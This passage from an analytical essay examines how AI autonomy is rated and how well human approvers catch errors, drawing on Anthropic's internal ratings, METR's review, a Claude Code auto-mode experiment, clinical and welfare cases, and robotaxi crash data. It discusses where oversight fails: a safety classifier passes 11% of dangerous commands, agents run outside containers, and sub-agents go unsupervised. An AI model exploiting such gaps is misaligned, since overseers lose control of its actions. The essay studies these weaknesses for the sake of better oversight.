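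Raters can agree much more closely when the material states the answer. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of the limits developers set on AI autonomy, two researchers separately classified the written answers of 67 of the 448 participants and reached a kappa of 0.94. This kappa was weighted to count near misses as partial agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.64. A developer's account of how much autonomy they want AI to have is also easier to classify than a working system.

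None of these raters had to interpret the CPT definitions or the AI Act, and none stood to lose money over the answer. A hospital and its supplier would probably agree on a system's role less often than neutral researchers, especially after an accident.

### How Anthropic rated its own research

Anthropic used AI raters to classify far more work than three researchers could. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks. It organised them into 542 nodes at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned Epoch AI's ratings.

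This method produced the 26% figure for August and one of less than 1% for February. Since more than 90% of the August work was at "collaborates" or higher, at least 64% must have been at "collaborates", the level just below "leads". If a more generous rater moved a tenth of that work up a level, the August figure would rise from 26% to about 32%. This could happen because the boundary between the two levels is not sharp. A researcher could easily direct one part of a task closely and only correct the rest in the same afternoon.

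The result also depends on how the raters weight the tasks. Suppose AI leads three of a team's ten tasks, but those three take up only 5% of the team's time. AI's share is 30% if raters count tasks and 5% if they count time. Neither figure shows whether those three tasks included the most important decision.

Using a separate Claude model as the rater is better than having one model rate its own account, but both models may share mistaken assumptions. Written records could also mislead them in the same direction. For example, if a researcher works out the important idea on a walk and then asks Claude to implement it, the records will contain a lot of Claude's work and perhaps one sentence of the researcher's.

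*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a reason for caution about agreement between AI raters. Its raters classified 18 defects in a system of AI agents, and agreed on the type of defect in 83% of cases and on its severity in 72%. The kappa for severity was 0.46, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.008 to 0.811, which is from almost pure chance to nearly perfect agreement. The paper does not present agreement between AI raters as a substitute for agreement between humans. Anthropic's sample is much larger, which reduces random error but not error from an assumption that all the raters share.

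The trend is more convincing than the level, because a consistent bias could hardly explain a rise from under 1% to 26% if the same kind of rater applied the same rules to both months. A change of rater or rules could explain some of the rise, so Anthropic should re-rate the old tasks whenever it changes either.

### What outsiders have checked

Epoch AI developed its scale outside Anthropic, but using an outside scale does not verify how Anthropic applied the definitions. METR has examined Anthropic's research more closely than any other outsider whose findings are public. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively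 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

This supports Anthropic's broader claim that AI now does a lot of useful research work. It doesn't confirm the 26% figure, because speed and role are different things. An AI system that only runs tests could double a team's pace without leading any tasks, and one that leads a quarter of the tasks might save little time if people have to redo its work. Readers also can't retrace METR's reasoning, because parts of its assessment are redacted.

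METR has been more critical of ratings by Anthropic's staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which the company relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions divided up the answers. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Replacing Claude's ratings with employees' opinions would therefore not clearly be an improvement.

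Experts can also disagree about a threshold even when they share the evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so METR probably didn't disagree just because it knew less.

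Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor the measurements from inside the company. They could start by having people rate 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often the raters agreed with each other and with Claude. That sample would estimate a 26% share to within about six percentage points, which is precise enough to expose a serious error. The check would take little effort compared with an 11-week investigation.

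### How a role drifts

A single setting can change a role that everyone agreed on at first. By default, AutoGen runs an agent's code inside a container, a closed-off environment that keeps the agent from directly altering the computer it runs on. Most applications Cihon and colleagues examined kept the defaults, but Composio consistently ran code outside the container. Another setting can let an agent continue after a delay if nobody answers, even though it supposedly always consults a human. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that moves the agent from level 5, at which it needs approval, to roughly level 6, at which it can proceed without a reply.

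Trust can change a system's role even if no one changes its settings. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of a company study, reports that the number of consecutive actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. This may reflect more trust, better models or both. Either way, people intervened less often, and no one had to decide to give Claude a bigger role.

The same system can also have different roles for different users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject. A classification based on the average user would therefore be wrong for many experts and beginners.

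Sub-agents make a system's role harder to identify. A user may talk to one agent that answers every question promptly while it runs many others that never contact a person. Cihon and colleagues note that one AutoGen feature can let an application create sub-agents without limit. Checking for a human in the system is a poor test of its role in such cases, because that person may supervise only the conversation and not the sub-agents' work.

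The amount of work a system produces also matters to its classification. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so staff now build tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic's own monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. In Epoch AI's definition of "leads", a human approves the outputs. If people approve outputs they have no time to read, some work rated "leads" may in practice be closer to "autonomous".

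The chest-scan software could go through all of these changes within a year, while the radiologist continues to sign every report. In January the radiologist rewrites a third of the drafts. In March the hospital changes a setting to keep low-ranked scans off the daytime list. By June the radiologist edits one draft in fifty, and in September the supplier's update adds a sub-agent that compares each scan with the patient's earlier ones.

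The CPT and IMDRF categories and the AI Act classification would probably be the same in September as in January, because they depend mainly on the product's output and purpose. The Epoch rating for drafting would rise from 3 to 4. Article 22 might apply to the ranking after March, and to the reports too if the radiologist's review became a token gesture. Feng's scheme would still classify the radiologist as a collaborator because the software allows editing, even though the radiologist now behaves like an approver.

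Classifying a system by its design gives a stable answer but can miss a change in its actual role. A scheme based on use can catch that change, but only if someone keeps collecting the evidence. Counting edits is not enough, because a radiologist may edit fewer of the system's drafts when the drafts improve.

### Who should reclassify, and when

The supplier knows about the September update, and the hospital knows about the March setting and how quickly its radiologists sign, so neither can keep the classification accurate alone. The supplier should reassess the role whenever an update adds a function, a tool or a sub-agent, or changes a default. The hospital should do so when it changes a setting, its staffing or how it uses the output.

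Trust grows gradually, so the hospital needs to set triggers for a review in advance. It could review the system's role if radiologists sign more than 95% of drafts unedited, or if the median time they spend on a scan falls by a third. Someone would then check whether anything was wrong, perhaps by giving radiologists a sample of scans without the drafts and comparing the reports. An annual review would catch changes that the triggers missed.

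For software agents, part of this could be automated. Cihon and colleagues hope to use AI graders to extend code inspection to many more applications, and a company could run a similar inspection before every release. The inspection would detect a deleted approval step or an agent moved outside its container, but not a person who had stopped reading what they were approving.

Both companies have reasons to classify the system in the way that suits them. The supplier may want to keep a doctor nominally in charge, and the hospital may not want to find out that its review has become a formality. For high-stakes systems, a regulator or an independent evaluator should therefore check a sample of classifications. Utah's prescription trial is a reasonable model because the state does not leave it to the company to declare that its system has become more independent.

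Frequent reclassification would reduce some of the certainty that makes assigned roles attractive. A radiologist could start the week as a collaborator and end it as an approver, with different duties and perhaps no time to meet them. Staff should therefore get notice of a new stated role, and it should apply only from a recorded date. A court should then determine the role on the day of the accident from both the classification in force and evidence of what people actually did.

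If the two differ, the party that could have seen the drift and corrected the classification should bear more of the responsibility. In the chest-scan example, that party would usually be the hospital for the hidden scans and the supplier for an unannounced sub-agent. The radiologist should be held responsible only if they knew the role had changed and had a practical way to object.

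## Whether a human who approves or supervises can catch errors

A radiologist who signs a draft report, a clerk who approves a refusal and a developer who lets an agent run a command are all held responsible for the outcome because they could have rejected what the system proposed. That is fair only if they had a reasonable chance of noticing the error. Researchers can measure that chance by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

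### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to look at the case, access to the facts behind the output, and enough knowledge of the subject to judge them. They must also be able to refuse without getting into trouble, and have few enough decisions to give each one more than a glance. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), collects cases in which at least one of these conditions was missing.

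Content moderators may have only seconds to judge a post that software has flagged. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, said in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly had too little training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of serious violence by a partner. Staff on Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, had the power to stop a wrong debt notice, but their performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued.

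Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and it exists even under good conditions. It is serious when checking an answer is as hard as producing it, but matters much less when checking is easy, as when a program cites the page where it found a date.

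People without a quick way to check may do the work again themselves. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks. This is a good way to find errors, but it saves no work, so few employers would allow time for it.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

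Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. In this mode, a program called a classifier reviews each action in place of the user and sorts it as safe or risky. The classifier is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

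Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

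Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The table shows these results per 1,000 dangerous commands.

| Who checks | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Human, average over the study | 136 | 864 |
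| Human, early in a session | 170 | 830 |
| Human, after 50 or more prompts | 50 | 950 |
| Classifier | 890 | 110 |
| Classifier and human, either can refuse | 896 | 104 |

The last row comes from counting the commands on which the classifier and the human testers disagreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six of the 116 that got past the classifier. A human approver reviewing the commands the classifier allowed would therefore have added almost no protection, although the company could still have held the approver responsible.

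In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. At some point, 62% of users have turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them. Plans come up less often and concern something users care about, so people evidently read them. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% rejection rate shows that users pay attention, but not necessarily that they can spot danger.

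There are good reasons to be cautious about the experiment. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since it also reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose company's database was at stake. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, so the bias could go either way. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between the people who had long and short sessions. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the classifier would have blocked.

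Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier works better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison wants more independent confirmation. One worry is that a classifier may have no way to recognise a malicious software package disguised as a routine step in running tests.

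Even if real developers were three times as alert as the testers, they would stop only about 41% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense for a few actions that a user has decided to examine, but the results give little reason to expect it to work when the user has already answered about 200 approval prompts that day.

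### Doctors with wrong advice

Physicians scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when AI suggestions contained errors, according to a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician. Doctors might be expected to catch errors better than developers, because diagnosis is a doctor's main job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a developer's. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. Their average scores were about 85% and 73% respectively.

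The course did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. But the 12-point gap probably overstates how far they were misled, because the comparison group had correct answers available. Some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

A 2023 study in *Radiology*, which EDPS also discusses, has the same limitation but found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Radiologists working alone would surely score above 20%, so the wrong suggestions must have lowered accuracy substantially. Experience reduced the effect,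 but not nearly enough to make a radiologist's signature a reliable safeguard.

More information does not always help either, because a simple explanation can make bad advice more convincing. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations significantly lowered accuracy when they came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Biro and colleagues (2025) directly counted how many errors reviewers caught, which none of these experiments did. They planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and were about as likely to notice an omission as a false statement. Their catch rate was around twice that of Anthropic's testers, but most of the errors would still have reached a patient.

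People do far better at some tasks. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested whether untrained people could spot pairs of photographs that face recognition software had wrongly attributed to one person. At the strictest security setting, they caught about 80%. The reviewers had both photographs, needed no special knowledge to compare them, and had nothing else to do.

However, the reviewers rejected 80% of false matches partly because they were quite suspicious of matches in general. They were moderately skilled at telling false matches from true ones. Their *sensitivity*, which measures this skill, was about 1, where 0 means guessing. Under the standard model for this measure, people with a sensitivity of 1 who reject 80% of false matches also reject about 44% of true ones. The study also found that stricter settings left fewer false matches but made the remaining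 ones harder to detect. The same may happen in medicine, since current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, but doctors may find the remaining ones harder to notice.

### Drivers who have to take over

A driver has less time than any of these reviewers. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, according to The Parliament Magazine. Nobody could have reacted in that time, though an attentive driver might have seen Herzberg without an alert. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on a phone.

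Simulator experiments give an idea of how long people need to take over from an automated car. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control on a simulated motorway when there was no emergency. The typical driver took about four and a half seconds, or about six when reading a magazine. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. A 2019 review of 129 studies, led by Bo Zhang, found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but many of those studies staged an emergency, and people react faster when they see one.

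Drivers who react faster to a warning don't necessarily drive better. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues gave 32 people either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. A driver who touches the wheel has responded, but may not yet know what is in the next lane.

For a Level 3 car, the slowest drivers matter more than the average. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but the slowest would have needed much longer. The British requirement that the car keep driving safely during the handover, and cope if the driver doesn't respond, is therefore much more useful than a fixed number of seconds.

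These experiments are fairly old, and the volunteers were awake and expected a request at some point. Somebody who has used the feature every day for a year without a request may well respond more slowly. But daily users would know the controls better than a volunteer in an unfamiliar simulator.

### Why override rates mislead

Most organisations never plant errors to test whether staff catch them, but they can count how often staff reject the software's advice. People on both sides of the argument cite these counts.

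Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) explains that the tool was officially advisory and the clerk was supposed to make the final decision. Yet *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, reports that staff accepted the profile in 99.4% of cases. In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time.

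Such figures look like rubber-stamping but, like the radiologist's unedited drafts, they could also reflect good advice. Suppose three offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations:

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful staff | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Poor tool, staff who rarely look | 200 | 6 | 0 | 0.6% | 194 |
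| Poor tool, staff who override at random | 200 | 90 | 360 | 45% | 470 |

The first two offices have the same override rate, but one has no errors left and the other has 194. The third office has by far the most independent staff but the worst results, because its staff undo far more good recommendations than bad ones. To tell these offices apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong.

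Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that the Polish profiling algorithm did not meet basic methodological standards, so excellent advice is an unlikely explanation for the 99.4%. The clerks had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from higher authorities, so the clerks were not simply careless. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same algorithm, traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention.

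The rate may also understate the clerks' influence. HIIG reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, but others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who steered the interview answers towards the desired profile would have changed the outcome without recording an override.

The European Commission's research centre found the opposite pattern, in which people often departed from the AI's advice but oversaw it poorly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a biased AI system or one designed to be fair. Both groups followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but they did not reject biased advice more often than fair advice. Changing the software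 helped more. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human reviewer. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this requirement as quickly becoming the default in American rules for public-sector AI.

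Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people mostly can't do the checking that oversight rules expect of them, and that the rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might have had to abandon a faulty or controversial algorithm can adopt it by promising that an official will make the final decision. The public feels safer than it should, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the supplier can both blame the official. Frequent overrides don't show that oversight works, because people often override good advice or let bias affect which advice they override.

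Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works before adopting the algorithm. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

The Polish system fits this criticism closely. Calling the profile advisory made it look as though a clerk decided, but the job centres gave clerks neither the time nor the freedom to do so. The argument is weaker if an agency would have used a system even without oversight rules. If those rules ended, an agency determined to cut costs might remove the official altogether, leaving nobody to catch even the obvious mistakes.

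A stronger reply is that most of these failures come from badly designed review, and that better designs work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides some of the best recent evidence. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who never responded to the claim, so nobody has challenged the creditor's paperwork. Reviewers checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements, with or without an assistant that cited the relevant documents. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and their time per requirement fell by over 25%. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

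The citations probably matter a great deal, because a reviewer can open the cited document and see whether the address matches, which takes much less effort than searching. But the reviewers were examining a creditor's claim with a program's help, which is easier than finding faults in a program's own decision. The result would not apply to an ECG algorithm whose signal the doctor cannot see.

Other designs try to keep the reviewer's judgement independent. Some radiology departments ask doctors to record their own reading before they see the AI's. Organisations can also have two people review each case, preferably without seeing each other's answers. But two inattentive reviewers can still miss most dangerous commands. If each stopped 13.6% of them, together they would stop only about 25%, even if their lapses were independent.

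Airport security uses a more promising method called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. This keeps screeners alert when real weapons are rare and lets the airport measure their catch rate, which override counts cannot provide.

Green accepts that better-designed review may help, so the two sides differ mainly over what should happen before anyone has shown that a design works. Green's argument is stronger here. The default-judgment result is encouraging, but it concerns one tool and one kind of case, and an agency shouldn't be able to rely on it for something quite different. Laboratory evidence also may not transfer to the workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks,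 which differ from what overseers actually do. This weakens both the discouraging and the encouraging results.

An organisation that wants to hold its approvers responsible should therefore measure how many errors they catch in their own jobs, at their normal workload and late in the shift. If most careful staff miss a planted error, it is hard to call someone careless for missing one like it. A bank could run this test by adding invented applications with known mistakes to the clerks' files, as long as it removed them before sending a letter or paying out a loan. The clerks should know that the bank does this, but not when. They may resent it, and they will resent it more if the bank uses the results to discipline them instead of giving them fewer files.

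## Whether a higher level of autonomy means more harm

If human approvers miss most errors, removing them may do less harm than it seems. Yet people often assume that each step up a scale of autonomy adds risk. A legislature that assumed this would put the heaviest duties on the systems rated most autonomous.

### Error rate, missed errors and severity

A simple formula shows what the assumption leaves out. It is an illustration, not a way to calculate real damages:

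expected harm per case = error rate × share of errors not caught × severity

A role level mainly describes whether a person has a chance to stop an error before it does damage, and it doesn't indicate how often the system is wrong. Most scales also leave out how severe the damage would be, although the IMDRF grid for medical software includes severity.

In an invented example, a bank's old program advises a clerk and is wrong about 10% of applicants. The clerk catches a fifth of its errors. A newer program decides alone and is wrong about 2% of applicants. An uncaught error costs €500 with either program.

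| Per 1,000 applications | Old program, clerk approves | New program, no clerk | New program, clerk approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors not caught | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| Harm | €40,000 | €10,000 | €8,000 |

The advisory program does four times as much harm as the autonomous one. The clerk would have to catch 80% of the advisory program's errors for the two to do equal harm, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

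The last column shows why the common assumption is still reasonable. With the same software, removing the clerk raises the harm from €8,000 to €10,000. More autonomy means more harm if the clerk catches any errors and nothing else changes. But organisations often remove the human when they install a better system, or one they believe is better.

The formula treats the factors as independent, but they affect one another. A clerk may relax when the program is nearly always right, and a program that acts immediately may make each error more harmful. The formula also leaves out good recommendations that the clerk wrongly rejects. It gives the harm per case, so a program that handles a hundred times as many cases can do more damage in total despite a lower error rate.

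### Crashes without a driver

Driving has the best data for testing the assumption. Waymo's robotaxis are at SAE Level 4 and carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared them with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. All three researchers work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The robotaxis had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

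During those years, companies had to report almost any contact with a driverless car to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. To make the counts comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the company's account of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of the 736 crashes, from all companies, passed this test, even when doubtful cases were counted as reportable. The judgement is subjective, but the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes the team considered clearly reportable, so the method probably overcounts Waymo crashes.

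The comparison of miles is less reliable. Waymo publishes its mileage, and the human mileage comes from federal highway statistics. The team excluded motorways from both because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, and neither set of mileage figures is detailed enough to correct for that. Waymo's advantage also varied widely by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had few miles, its crash rate was slightly higher than the human one.

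Nobody died in a Waymo crash in the study, but this is weak evidence that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over the same 50 million miles, so there was roughly a one in three chance of seeing none even if Waymo was no safer.

About half of the crashed Waymo cars were also empty, so they had no occupants to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes compared and 66% of the human ones. When Jang excluded the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so by this estimate they accounted for about 42% of the gap. A city may still see a benefit in exposing fewer people to crashes, unless empty robotaxis add traffic.

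Jang also used an AI model to work out from the companies' accounts which vehicle had hit the other. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, which is a reason to be careful with the accounts. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same accounts when they found that Waymo's cars rarely run into others. The points of contact support their finding. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

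Waymo also reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An earlier analysis in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Waymo. Both analyses are Waymo's own, but the insurers' institute used different counting rules and reached almost the same figure as the 82%.

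Insurance claims data doesn't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This second comparison is the closest anyone has come to comparing a driverless service with assisted driving, but it rests on very few claims. Waymo had two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected at the rate for all drivers.

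### Crashes with driver assistance

The evidence for Level 2 features is much less encouraging, even though a human watches the road. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studied claims for Nissan Rogues built between 2017 and 2019. Cars with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. According to IIHS (2024), adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. Results for BMWs were similar.

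Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then looked at police reports on the same models in 17 states. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, the Level 2 system, had 62% fewer rear-end crashes than cars without any of these features, compared with 54% fewer for Rogues that had emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. The extra reduction may not come from ProPILOT Assist, because it was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. It was also greatest in the dark, probably in part because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights.

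There is better evidence for emergency braking, which is only Level 0 in J3016. HLDI's recent study of Mazdas found 13% fewer property damage claims with this feature alone, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) explains that the benefits grow as carmakers add other crash-avoidance features. Emergency braking also acts without the driver's permission, but only when the driver has failed, whereas a Level 2 system does the routine work and leaves the driver to notice when it fails.

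The Nissans and BMWs are now fairly old, and newer Level 2 systems may be better. Tesla's published figures show more miles between collisions for cars using its supervised system than for manual driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) objects that such disclosures generally compare a system with average driving instead of with similar cars and drivers. The average includes many old cars with no safety technology.

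It is tempting to put the Waymo and Level 2 results side by side and conclude that Level 4 is safer. The two kinds of study measure different things:

| | Driverless services | Level 2 features |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles driven with nobody at the wheel | Insured cars that have the feature, whether it is on or off |
| Comparison | Human drivers in the same cities | The same models without the feature |
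| Roads | City streets | All roads, with motorways examined separately in the police data |
| What a crash reflects | The company's system | The system and the driver together, or the driver alone |

Federal crash reports can't establish whether a higher level of autonomy means more harm. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the operator of a driverless car must report a crash that causes property damage above a set threshold. A carmaker must report a Level 2 crash only if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports criticised NHTSA for no longer requiring reports of other Level 2 crashes in which the car was towed away. Carmakers may also never hear about a crash in a privately owned car. Because companies don't have to report mileage, NHTSA does not adjust the totals for distance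 driven.

Even towing doesn't indicate the same amount of damage for the two kinds of car. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the automated car had usually been hit while stationary. Fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

A better test would compare the same technology with and without a person in charge. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) came close to this in San Francisco. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as human Uber drivers. Driverless cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, crashed significantly more often than either. This supports the common assumption that more autonomy means more harm, but does not isolate the effect of removing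 the safety driver, since the driverless cars may have operated at different hours and on different streets. Waymo's cars were also at Level 4 but had a lower crash rate in San Francisco than the human drivers, which shows that two services at the same level can differ greatly.

### Mammograms with one reader fewer

Medical researchers can test a change of role more cleanly than road safety researchers because they can plan the change in advance. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden, the ScreenTrustCAD study had two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of about 55,600 women. One radiologist and the AI together would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists and 246 for the AI alone.

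The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which AI assigned one radiologist to read most mammograms and two to read those with the highest risk scores. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary screening group. False alarms were about as common in both groups, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

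Finding more cancers may not be a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings and include those the first screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial ruled out a meaningful increase but did not establish a decrease.

In terms of the formula, the hospitals gave up part of a check and more than made up for it with fewer errors at the start. But in both trials a radiologist looked at every mammogram and people decided whom to call back, so neither trial justifies letting software clear women by itself. In MASAI, radiologists also saw where the AI had found something suspicious, so some of the improvement may come from that advice rather than from the reduced reading.

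### What Anthropic's agent study measured

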